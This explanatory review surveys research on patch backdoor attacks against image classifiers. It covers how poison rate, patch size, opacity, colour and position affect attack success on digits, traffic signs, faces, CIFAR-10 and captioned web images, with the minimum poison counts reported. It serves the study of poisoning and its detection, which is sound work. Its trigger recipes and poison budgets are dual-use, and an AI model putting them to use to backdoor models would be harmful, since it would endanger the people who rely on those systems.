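# How poison rate, patch size, position and color affect patch backdoors in image classifiers

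## How a patch backdoor is planted and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model during training so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and otherwise behaves normally. For image classifiers, the simplest trigger is a patch, a small visible pattern stamped over part of the picture. If an attacker slips enough stamped images into the training set, all labeled "deer" (the target class), the resulting classifier may still label ordinary trucks correctly but label trucks with the patch as deer. Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017. It is a practical concern because people often train classifiers on images that somebody else collected and labeled.

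Most of the evidence comes from small images. In the critical review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10, a convenient set for worked examples, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally into ten classes such as truck, deer and frog.

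### Training and stamping

An image classifier is a function that uses many adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an image's pixels into a probability for each class. During training, a loss function gives each image a penalty, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the image's label, whether or not that label is correct. The training procedure takes a small random batch of images, makes small changes to the parameters calculated to lower the batch's penalties, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Images that the model gets wrong affect these changes most, which *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses to explain why models learn backdoors.

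For the stamping, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, give a formula that covers both solid and see-through patches:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger, x′ is the stamped image and α is the opacity. The calculation is done separately for each pixel and color channel. Outside the patch α is 0, so the image is unchanged. Under a solid patch α is 1, so the trigger replaces the original pixels. Li and colleagues used a solid square of 3×3 pixels for one attack and a square with α = 0.2 for another. Under a white patch, a pixel of brightness 100 (on a scale from 0 to 255) becomes 255 at α = 1 and 131 at α = 0.2.

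Subtracting x from both sides gives the change the patch makes, α(t − x). The trigger strength is the length of this change as a vector over all pixels. It is proportional to the opacity, to the contrast between patch and background, and to the square root of the patch's area, so doubling the patch's side length quadruples its pixels and doubles the strength.

Most of the attacks that Li and colleagues surveyed used a static trigger, which has the same appearance and position in every training and test image. This makes the backdoor sensitive to where the patch is placed at test time.

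### Dirty labels and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the patch on images from any class and changes their labels to the target class. If the target is "deer", the training set then contains patched images of frogs, ships and trucks, all labeled "deer". Only the patch connects these images to that label, so the easiest way to reduce the training loss on them is to learn to associate the patch with "deer".

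In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the patch only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. A patched deer labeled "deer" will not alarm anyone who checks the labels by hand. However, the model learns little about the patch from such an image, because it can recognize the deer without it. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues found that about 75 dirty-label images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to install a backdoor. With plain clean-label stamping, 1,250 images (a quarter of the target class) brought the success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

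They then made clean-label poisoning work by altering the images before stamping them, so that the animal or vehicle was harder for a model to recognize but not for a person. With one version of this method, 75 poisoned images raised the success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Measurements during training support their explanation. The model's loss on the poisoned images with the patch removed stayed high throughout training, so the model had been classifying these images by the patch and had learned little about their contents.

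Plain clean-label stamping may work in some settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) includes a version that omits the altered images and uses more stamped ones instead, and does not treat it as a failure. Still, dirty-label poisoning remains the standard case. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls it the canonical strategy, and Abad and colleagues found in their 2025 review that researchers test the vast majority of defenses only against dirty-label attacks. A success rate quoted without further comment is therefore usually for a dirty-label attack.

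### Poison rate and poison count

The poison count is the number of stamped training images. The poison rate is that count as a share of either the whole training set or one class, depending on the paper, so the same rate can mean different numbers of images. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the whole training set is 500 images. If all 500 come from one class, as they must in clean-label poisoning, they make up 10% of that class's 5,000 images. Turner and colleagues give rates by class, so their 6% is 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole set.

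Li and colleagues use both meanings of poison rate in a single appendix. They set the rate to 0.25 for both a solid-patch attack and a clean-label attack, but it is a share of the whole training set for the first and of the target class for the second. With 50,000 training images, the solid-patch attack poisons 12,500 images and the clean-label attack poisons 1,250.

A smaller difference is whether poisoned images replace the originals or are added to them. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a separate study from the 2025 review, replaced clean images with their stamped versions, which keeps the training set the same size. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, added m poisoned images to n clean ones and defined the rate as m/(n + m). The choice hardly matters at low rates. Adding 500 poisoned images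 to 50,000 clean ones gives a rate of 0.99%, while replacing 500 of the 50,000 gives 1%. But the 25% rate that Wenger and colleagues used for their main comparison means adding one poisoned image for every three clean ones, or 33% of the clean set. The same rate also means more poisoned images in a larger training set, since 1% of a million images is 10,000.

### Patch size by width and by area

Papers give patch size as a share of either the image's area or its width. A 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.88% of the area, and is 9.4% as wide as the image. For a square patch on a square image, the share of area is the square of the share of width, so a patch 8% as wide as the image covers 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of it.

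| Square patch | Share of image width | Share of image area |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of the width | 4% | 0.16% |
| 6% of the width | 6% | 0.36% |
| 8% of the width | 8% | 0.64% |
| 3×3 pixels on 32×32 | 9.4% | 0.88% |
| 30×30 pixels on 224×224 | 13.4% | 1.79% |
| 8×8 pixels on 32×32 | 25% | 6.25% |

*Sleeper Agent* (2021), a paper on clean-label backdoors, reports patch size as a percentage of image area: 6.25% for an 8×8 patch on CIFAR-10 and 1.79% for a 30×30 patch on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs. The 2023 experiments by Abad and colleagues instead use percentages of image width: 4, 6 and 8%. Their 6% patch therefore covers about 1/17 as much of the image as *Sleeper Agent*'s 6.25% patch.

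The mix-up can affect a paper's own reasoning. Abad and colleagues chose their three patch sizes to cover most of those in earlier work, which they list in a table. The table gives 1% and 6% for a paper by Saha and colleagues. These appear to be shares of area, judging by *Sleeper Agent*, which reuses that paper's patches. The results for "large" patches in Abad and colleagues' 2023 experiments come from patches that cover at most 0.64% of the image. That is smaller than the ordinary 3×3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image and, if the table's figures are shares of area, far smaller than the patch listed at 6%.

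### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the patch. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of an unpoisoned model trained the same way. In most of Turner and colleagues' runs, poisoning did not appear to reduce clean accuracy, which stayed at 92% with data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and at 87% without. But when they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model relied on the patch alone to recognize that class and misclassified every test image of it that lacked the patch. Even this lowers overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most ten percentage points, because each class is a tenth of the test set.

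The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped test images that the model assigns to the target class. Abad and colleagues define it in their 2025 review as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. This definition doesn't specify whether those inputs include images that already belong to the target class. Researchers handle these images in different ways, and each way gives a different floor, which is the ASR of a model with no backdoor.

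If every test image counts, the attack success rate (ASR) has a floor of about 10% on ten equal classes, however good the model is. Each image is assigned to exactly one class, so the rates for the ten possible targets must add up to 100%. Wenger and colleagues' face classifier told ten people apart with 99 to 100% accuracy, and their models without a backdoor had an ASR of 10% when averaged over all ten targets. Abad and colleagues (2023) compute ASR on a fully stamped test set, and their failed attacks score around 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a set with 200 classes, where the floor is 0.5%, failed attacks score near zero.

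Turner and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, leave out images of the target class when they measure attack success, so only mistakes can raise a clean model's score. For a clean classifier with ten classes and 92.5% accuracy, the average score across the ten possible targets is 7.5%/9, or about 0.8%. This floor assumes that the patch does not cause extra errors by covering something important.

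Measuring success on only one source class also changes the floor, which is the rate that a model without a backdoor reaches. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study an attack that changes only the training labels, not the images, and they measure success on the 1,000 test images of a single class. Their models trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat". Because a clean model already mistakes some dogs for cats, a 6% success rate would be some evidence of a backdoor for trucks but not for dogs.

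For ten equal classes the two main conventions convert easily. If the stamped images of the target class all stay in that class, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \text{ASR}_{\text{excluding target}}$$

Including target-class images raises an ASR of 99% only to 99.1%, but the change is large relative to a low ASR. A reported 12% is a weak but real effect if target-class images are excluded, but almost nothing if they are included, since it converts to 2.2% without them. This matters most when measuring how few poisoned images or how small a patch an attack needs, because the interesting results there come from attacks that barely work.

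### Measuring without the patch

A high ASR shows that the poisoned model classifies stamped images as the target class, but not that the patch is the cause. To show that, one also has to run the same test images through the model without the patch and compare the results.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, reports an attack in which the patch had no measurable effect. The data were about 9,600 recordings of passing vehicles, converted to spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Dahme stamped a white 12×12-pixel square on 48 truck spectrograms, relabeled them "car" and trained a small image classifier. The classifier labeled 94.87% of test trucks as cars, both with the patch and without it. In other runs, Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks without stamping a patch, and the figure was 95.7%.

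Dahme attributes this to the small size of the class. The 48 clips are 0.5% of the whole collection but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set, and with so many of them labeled "car" the model no longer learned to recognize trucks. The failure barely showed in overall accuracy, which was 87.44% against 87.6% for the clean model. Trucks make up less than 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

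The 94.87% result probably rests on a few dozen clips, since it matches 37 out of 39, and 39 would be a 15% test share of the 260 or so trucks. The change in accuracy is also hard to explain. Dahme puts the clean model's rate of labeling trucks as cars at about zero. If that model had been recognizing the trucks, losing 95% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but it fell by 0.16. Dahme considers a drop of that size too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. The clean model may also have been bad at trucks already and put them in some other class. Either explanation leaves the rates equal with and without the patch, which rules out a working backdoor.

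CIFAR-10 experiments are less exposed to this problem, as long as they measure ASR over all the non-target classes. A poisoned model with 92% clean accuracy misclassifies 8% of unstamped images, so it can assign at most about 9% of the non-target images to the target class without the patch. An ASR of 95% must therefore come mostly from the patch. The 9% limit doesn't apply when ASR is measured on a single source class, because the errors could all fall on that class and affect 80% of its images.

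## The first measurements, 2017: digits, traffic signs and faces

Two papers from 2017 were the first to measure how a trigger's appearance and the amount of poison affect a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked with handwritten digits and traffic signs, and the lowest poison rate they report is 10% of the training set. Four months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in a face-recognition model by poisoning about 0.01% of the training set. The rates differ more because the two groups assumed different kinds of attacker than because they used different triggers.

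### A bright pixel on handwritten digits

The digit images in MNIST are grayscale and 28×28 pixels. Gu and colleagues used a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns by sliding learned filters over the image. It reached 99.5% accuracy when trained without poison. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel (0.13% of the image's area) and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. The dark background also gave the trigger high contrast.

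Gu and colleagues poisoned the training set by adding stamped copies of randomly chosen images with changed labels. In the single-target attack, they labeled stamped images of one digit as another digit, and tested all 90 possible pairs. In the all-to-all attack, they labeled every stamped digit as the next digit up, so the network had to detect the trigger and still recognize the digit.

The single-target attack almost never failed with the single-pixel trigger. The highest error on stamped images for any pair was 0.09%, when 1s were supposed to become 5s, which is one of MNIST's 1,135 test images of the digit 1. Gu, Liu and colleagues report in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* that the error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67% over the 90 networks, compared with 0.5% for the clean network. The all-to-all attack had an average error of 0.56% on stamped images and 0.48% on clean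 ones. Since the clean network also misclassifies 0.5% of digits, most of the attack's failures on stamped images could be misread digits rather than missed triggers.

These results don't show whether the larger pattern works better than the single pixel. Gu and colleagues report the 90 single-target results only for the pixel, and they don't state which trigger produced the all-to-all figures. The errors were also so close to zero that a larger pattern could hardly have lowered them.

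They also tried poison rates of 10, 33 and 50%. Higher rates raised the error on clean images and lowered the error on stamped images. The chart's axis runs only from 0.5% to 1.1%, so each error changed by at most about 0.6 percentage points. The curves are probably for the all-to-all attack, because the single-target errors on stamped images are far too low to appear on that axis.

If the rates are shares of the enlarged training set, 50% means one stamped copy for every clean image, and 10% means about 6,700 stamped images added to MNIST's 60,000 clean ones. The attack already worked at 10%, so the experiment did not show the rate at which it starts to fail. In the lecture notes *Poisoning attacks*, Severi and Oprea (2021) call the amount of poison very large and say that an attacker could use less, with somewhat less success.

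### Stickers on traffic signs

For the traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used a detector that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the triggers in digitally and scaled them to each sign, but did not tilt them to match its angle. They labeled stop signs with a trigger as "speed limit".

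| Sticker in training | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy as comparable to that of the clean detector. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 points with the flower and by 12 with the bomb. They don't discuss this loss or give the poison rate for the signs. These results aren't enough to rank the stickers, which differ in color, outline and detail all at once. The success rates are within four points of each other, and there are no repeated runs to show how much they would vary by chance.

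A second attack put a yellow square sticker on signs of all three kinds and gave them random wrong labels. The poisoned detector's accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The clean detector also did worse on them, with 82.0% accuracy instead of 90.0%, presumably because the sticker hides part of the sign. It still recognized 81.3% of stickered stop signs, so without a backdoor at most 18.7% of them could have been classified as speed-limit signs, far below the 90.3% success rate for the yellow square.

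Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned detector labeled the sign a speed-limit sign and gave that label a probability of 95%. The researchers report no photograph of the same sign without the note. The result suggests that a backdoor trained with digital stickers can respond to a paper one, but one photograph can't show how often.

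Unlike the trigger in the digit experiment, the sticker in the sign experiment did not have a fixed place in the picture. It was always at the bottom of the sign, but the signs appeared at different sizes and angles during training, a slight variation that Severi and Oprea point out. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed dedicated to the trigger. They found none in the first layer of the sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. They attribute this difference partly to the changing scale and angle.

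### Patterns and glasses on faces

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their main model, a nine-layer network called DeepID, took 47×55-pixel images and correctly identified 97.83% of clean test images. An answer counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. Given this threshold and the number of people to choose from, a model without a backdoor should have an ASR close to zero, so even an ASR of 7% is a real effect.

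Each pass through the training data drew 90 images of every person, or 115,470 in total. Most poison counts in the experiments are round percentages of this total, such as 57 (0.05%), 115 (0.1%) and 1,154 (1%). The table gives counts at which each kind of trigger worked well.

| Trigger | Opacity in training | Opacity at test | Poison count | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph | – | – | 5 | 100% |
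| Medium glasses, either type | 1 | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | above 90% |
| Medium black-frame glasses | 0.2 | 1 | 577 | above 90% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97.4% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image | 0.02 | 0.2 | 230 | 91.8% |

The five-image attack by Chen and colleagues uses a single face photograph instead of a patch. They made five copies of the photograph with slight noise and labeled them as a different person. At test time they used the same photograph, with and without fresh noise, and all ten repetitions reached 100% attack success. The model only had to memorize one picture, whereas a pattern or a pair of glasses has to work on any face. That is harder to learn and took at least ten times as many images in most of their tests.

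#### Opacity

The whole-image patterns are the best evidence on opacity, because Chen and colleagues varied opacity separately in training and at test time. A more opaque trigger at test time always raised the attack success rate. With 577 poisoned training images, each blended with random noise at an opacity of 0.2, the success rate was 6.8% at a test opacity of 0.1, 75.0% at 0.2 and nearly 100% at 0.5.

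Higher opacity in training did not always help. When Chen and colleagues lowered the training opacity of the noise from 0.2 to 0.1, again with 577 images, the ASR rose from 6.8% to 28.0% at a test opacity of 0.1 and from 75.0% to 85.9% at 0.2. With only 115 images, the same change lowered the ASR at a test opacity of 0.2 from 53.7% to 38.5%. A faint trigger may take more images to learn, but a model that has learned it may also respond to fainter versions. The spread between runs is not reported, so small differences may be due to chance.

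At the lowest training opacity, 0.02, a pattern over all 2,585 pixels has about the same trigger strength as one solid pixel with the same contrast. Even so, 115 training images with the cartoon at this opacity gave an ASR of 83.0% when the test opacity was 0.2, which made the trigger ten times as strong as in training.

Poisoning reduced clean accuracy only slightly in these experiments. Accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images, and the lowest result was 95.6%, with 1,154 poisoned images using the faintest cartoon.

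#### Size and color

Chen and colleagues pasted two kinds of glasses onto the faces, black-frame reading glasses and purple sunglasses, in several sizes. At full opacity, 57 images were enough for an ASR of about 90% with a medium pair of either kind. When they lowered the training opacity to 0.2 and kept the glasses solid at test time, the medium sunglasses still exceeded 90% with 57 images, but the large black frames reached only 7.25%. The medium black frames reached only 22.13% with 115 images. With 577 images, every pair they tried exceeded 90%.

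Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. This fits the idea of trigger strength, since a larger area can make up for lower opacity. But the two pairs also differ in color, and a see-through black frame may stand out less than a purple lens against dark eyes and eyebrows. Neither pair was recolored, so the experiment can't separate the effect of area from that of contrast.

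#### Real glasses and a different network

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends from five angles, wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses. For each person in turn, they trained on the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 images with the glasses digitally pasted on, again at an opacity below 1. They then tested on that person's five photographs. With the sunglasses, the attack's success rate reached 100% for two of the five people with 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the others even with 200. With the reading glasses, it reached at least 20%, or one of the five test photographs, for everyone after 80 images. The attack also worked on some pictures taken almost from the side, but the training photographs covered the same range of angles. Later experiments with physical triggers used many more photographs.

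The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the network, even with the same trigger and the same people. In a second set of tests, Chen and colleagues used VGG-Face, a larger model that other researchers had already trained on clean faces, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Some triggers needed more images than on DeepID. Solid medium sunglasses took 230 images to pass 90%. The cartoon, at a training opacity of 0.05 and a test opacity of 0.2, took 1,154 to reach 92.7%, while DeepID had reached 95.7% with 230. The random noise needed fewer, reaching 99.9% with 11 images.

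### Why the poison budgets differ

The attacker in *BadNets* is the company or person who trains the model. A user supplies the training data and network design and gets back a trained model. The attacker can see all the data, change any label, adjust the training settings or edit the network's parameters directly. The only limits are that the design must stay the same and the model must pass the user's accuracy check on clean images.

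Gu and colleagues used this freedom to do two things that someone who can only add images to a training set can't do. In some of the digit attacks, they had to change the training settings to get the training error to settle. In another experiment, they multiplied the input weights of a poisoned detector's trigger neurons by 20 before retraining it on clean Swedish traffic signs. The retrained detector's accuracy was 68.3% without the sticker and 45.1% with it, compared with 74.9% and 61.6% when the weights weren't multiplied.

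Chen and colleagues studied that weaker attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can slip in only a few images without being noticed. Because this attacker's main constraint is the number of poisoned images, they looked for low counts. An attacker who runs the whole training process has no such reason to keep the count low. The 10% in *BadNets* is the lowest poison rate Gu and colleagues tried, not an estimate of the minimum the attack needs. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues later needed only 75 dirty-label images, and other researchers have since searched for the minimum directly.

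The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set. About 6,700 digits against 57 faces is a factor of roughly 120. The shares, 10% and 0.0095%, differ by a factor of about 1,000 because the face dataset is much larger. But the 57 images would be a substantial part of the target class. The average person in the face dataset has about 470 images, so adding 57 poisoned ones would make them around 11% of the images with that person's label.

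### Place, color and moved patches

Neither group varied the trigger's position systematically. The digit triggers were always in the bottom right corner, and the stickers were always at the bottom of the sign. The glasses sat over the eyes of faces already aligned in the dataset, and the cartoon and the noise filled the whole image. Neither group changed a trigger's color while keeping its shape and size the same. Chen and colleagues tested their models with the wrong pair of glasses and got an ASR of 0%, so the models had not learned to react to just any glasses. But they swapped the whole pair, so the test doesn't show whether changing only the color would have broken the backdoor.

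Neither group tested a patch in a different position from the one used in training. The digit results are especially hard to extend to other positions because the corner was dark in every clean image, whereas a bright pixel near the middle can be part of the digit.

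## Does the share or the number of poisoned images matter?

An attacker has to stamp more images as the dataset grows if a patch backdoor's success depends on the poison rate. If it depends on the number of stamped images instead, a few hundred could be as effective among millions of clean images as among thousands.

The number of poisoned images can be expected to matter because training usually goes through the whole dataset many times, and each pass, called an epoch, includes every poisoned image once. With 50 poisoned images and 100 epochs, the model trains on a poisoned image 5,000 times, however many clean images there are. The clean images don't carry the patch, so they don't contradict what the model learns about it. But with more clean images in the dataset, the model also trains on more of them between poisoned images, which could weaken the link between the patch and the target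 class.

### One percent at nine dataset sizes

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of a CIFAR-10 training set while keeping the poison rate at 1% of the whole set. The number of poisoned images rose from 5 out of 500 to 500 out of 50,000. The paper tested four clean-label attacks, only two of which used a patch.

Of the two patch attacks, the clean-label backdoor comes from Turner and colleagues. It alters images of the target class and then stamps them with a patch, here a 3×3 one in the lower right corner. Schwarzschild and colleagues limited how much any pixel could change, which made the patch in the training images faint, and then trained a new network on the poisoned set. In the hidden-trigger attack, an 8×8 patch appears only on test images. The attacker slightly changes the training images so that a network represents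 them internally much as it represents patched images. The victim then retrains only the last layer of a network that already classifies CIFAR-10. Feature collision and convex polytope use no patch, and each targets a single test photograph chosen in advance.

| Training images | Poisoned images | Clean-label backdoor (3×3 patch) | Hidden trigger (8×8 patch) | Feature collision (no patch) | Convex polytope (no patch) |
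|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6% | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 35% | 47% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 2% | 43% | 67% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% | 72% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% | 80% | 43% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% | 78% | 26% |

These percentages are shares of repeated trials, not of test images. In each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues picked new images to poison and checked whether the model misclassified one test image. Each percentage comes from roughly 50 to 100 trials and has a standard error of about 4 to 7 percentage points.

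With 1% of the training images poisoned, the clean-label backdoor almost always failed on a training set of 20,000 images and almost always worked on one of 50,000, while the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. A poison rate is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset size, and Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that attacks on datasets of different sizes can't be compared by matching their poison rates.

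The experiment doesn't show that the number of poisoned images is the right measure either, because the number and the size of the dataset rose together. The clean-label backdoor may have improved because the network trained on 500 poisoned images instead of 200, or because it trained on more clean images. A standard network trained from scratch on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached only about 60% clean accuracy, and a model that inaccurate may also learn the patch differently. The convex polytope attack did worse with 500 poisoned images than with five, because the clean data had also grown a hundredfold.

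Schwarzschild and colleagues then repeated the test with all four attacks in one common setting. They used a network pretrained on a different set of photographs, allowed smaller changes to the training images and gave the patch attacks a 5×5 patch. Neither patch attack succeeded more than 10% of the time at any dataset size, which is too low to show a trend. Raising the poison rate didn't help. With the training set fixed at 2,500 images, they tried 250 poisoned images, as many as the target class contained. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 1% of the time and the hidden trigger 10%, even when the attacker knew the network.

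The patch also affects how often an attack succeeds, even when the number and rate of poisoned images stay the same. In the original setting, an attack with 500 poisoned images and the 3×3 patch succeeded in 86% of trials (a separate run from the 92% in the table), and a 5×5 patch raised this to 97%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the 3×3 size but used the picture from the hidden-trigger patch, success fell to 2%. For the hidden-trigger attack with 800 images, success rose from 20% with a 3×3 patch to 69% with an 8×8 patch.

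### Ordinary and optimized images at equal counts

Dirty-label attacks need far fewer images. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, measured how the ASR rises as the number of poisoned images grows from a handful to a thousand. They trained on 8,000 clean images, using only the trucks and deer from CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3×3 checkered patch, stamped at a random position on trucks labeled "deer". They compared ordinary stamped trucks with the same number of images optimized to plant the backdoor.

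With no poisoned images, the network classified 6.2% of stamped test trucks as deer. This rate was 6.3% with one ordinary poisoned image and only 9.8% with ten, but ten optimized images raised it to 36.0%. With 30 images, it reached 20.6% for ordinary images and 65.5% for optimized ones. Ordinary images gave 73.4% with 100 images and 94.3% with 300. Clean accuracy stayed above 92.6% throughout.

Hayase and Oh report in their abstract that an attack can reach an ASR of 90% with a tenth as many poisoned images if those images are optimized. They got this result with faint vertical stripes over the whole picture rather than a patch; 30 optimized images gave 90.7% and 300 ordinary ones gave 89.3%. With the patch, 30 optimized images did slightly worse than 100 ordinary ones, so optimization cut the number of images needed by a factor of about three at most. Hayase and Oh also note that their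 patch attacks were weaker.

Their most extreme result also came from stripes. On a pair of ImageNet classes, slot machines and Australian terriers, one ordinary poisoned image gave an ASR of 46% and one optimized image gave 100%, measured on 50 test images. This happened only when they trained the network from scratch; when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, one poisoned image of either kind gave 0%. These stripe results are not evidence that one image stamped with a patch would be enough. Later theoretical work examines when a single poisoned example can suffice.

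### The lowest rates that gave about 90% success

A backdoor planted with few images tends to be harder to detect, so researchers who build backdoor detectors have a reason to look for small poison rates. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) set each attack to the minimum rate that gave a high ASR (about 90%). They report averages over ten poisoned models per attack. Each model's patch was a static trigger with a randomly chosen pattern and position.

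The experiments used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and part of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. GTSRB has 39,209 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. From TinyImageNet, the experiments used the first 40 classes, with 500 training images each, or 20,000 in all. The rates below are for dirty-label attacks on images from all the non-target classes.

A solid 3×3 patch needed 0.1% of the training set to reach an ASR of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 (50 images) and 97.9% on GTSRB (about 39 images). On TinyImageNet, a 5×5 patch needed 1% (200 images) to reach 95.7%. Poisoning with the 3×3 patch left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged at 91.6%.

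The one-pixel trigger changed one pixel by 75, on a scale of 0 to 255, in every color channel. It needed 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and about 431 on GTSRB to reach an ASR of about 91%. On TinyImageNet, the attack that Yang and colleagues list as "1-pixel" changed four pixels and still needed 1,000 poisoned images, 5% of the set, to reach 89.1%.

A 3×3 patch at an opacity of 0.2 needed 2,500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, about 196 on GTSRB and 2,000 on TinyImageNet. The fainter and smaller triggers needed more images than the solid patch on every dataset. Lowering the opacity multiplied the number by 50 on CIFAR-10 but by only 5 on GTSRB.

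These rates were enough for the attacks to work, but some are probably not the minimum. On CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned images gave an ASR of 99.9%, well above the 90% that Yang and colleagues were aiming for, so fewer would probably have been enough. They don't report how much they lowered the rate at each step. When they poisoned only seven source classes on GTSRB, they used 3.2% for the solid patch, the faint patch and the single pixel, and the solid patch reached 100%. A fine search would be unlikely to give the same rate for three such different triggers.

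Limiting the attack to one source class on CIFAR-10 did not raise the number of poisoned images needed for the solid patch, but it lowered the ASR. With 50 stamped images from a single class, the model classified 92.2% of that class's stamped test images as the target class, along with 54.3% of stamped images from the other classes. The poison rate needed rose from 0.5% to 3% for the single pixel and fell from 5% to 2% for the faint patch. There is no obvious reason why a narrower attack should need six times as many images with one trigger and fewer than half as many with another, which also suggests that the search was coarse.

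### Patches on captioned images

Large image models now often learn from captioned pictures collected from the web. These datasets are so large that an attacker could not plausibly match the poison rates of earlier attacks on labeled data. According to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), doing so would mean changing a million images in the dataset behind CLIP, OpenAI's best-known model of this type. The paper found that far smaller rates can be enough.

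Contrastive training adjusts a model that turns images and captions into vectors, so that each image's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify an image, the model picks the phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", whose vector is closest to the image's. The training data has no class labels to change, so Carlini and Terzis paired stamped images with captions that mentioned the target class, which is the counterpart of dirty-label poisoning.

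Carlini and Terzis trained models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. They stamped a 16×16-pixel checkerboard patch, 7% of the image's width, in the upper left corner of 224×224-pixel images. With 300 stamped images, 0.01% of the set, the attack success rate (ASR) reached about 50%. Without a backdoor it would be close to zero, because the models chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Across 32 models trained at each poison rate, they found no statistically significant loss of clean accuracy.

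The lowest poison rate in the paper's text is 0.0005%, which would be 15 images, but the chart of the same experiment starts at 150 images, or 0.005%. The figure in the text probably has an extra zero, so there is no reason to cite this experiment as an example of a patch backdoor with 15 images.

The table collects the main patch results so far. Rates are shares of the whole training set.

| Source | Training images | Patch | Poison count | Poison rate | ASR | Labels |
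|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayase and Oh | 8,000 (trucks and deer) | 3×3, random position | 30 ordinary | 0.37% | 20.6% | Dirty |
| Hayase and Oh | 8,000 (trucks and deer) | 3×3, random position | 30 optimized | 0.37% | 65.5% | Dirty |
| Hayase and Oh | 8,000 (trucks and deer) | 3×3, random position | 300 ordinary | 3.6% | 94.3% | Dirty |
| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 3×3 | 50 | 0.1% | 99.9% | Dirty |
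| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | One pixel | 250 | 0.5% | 91.3% | Dirty |
| Yang and colleagues | 39,209 (GTSRB) | 3×3 | about 39 | 0.1% | 97.9% | Dirty |
| Yang and colleagues | 39,209 (GTSRB) | One pixel | about 431 | 1.1% | 90.8% | Dirty |
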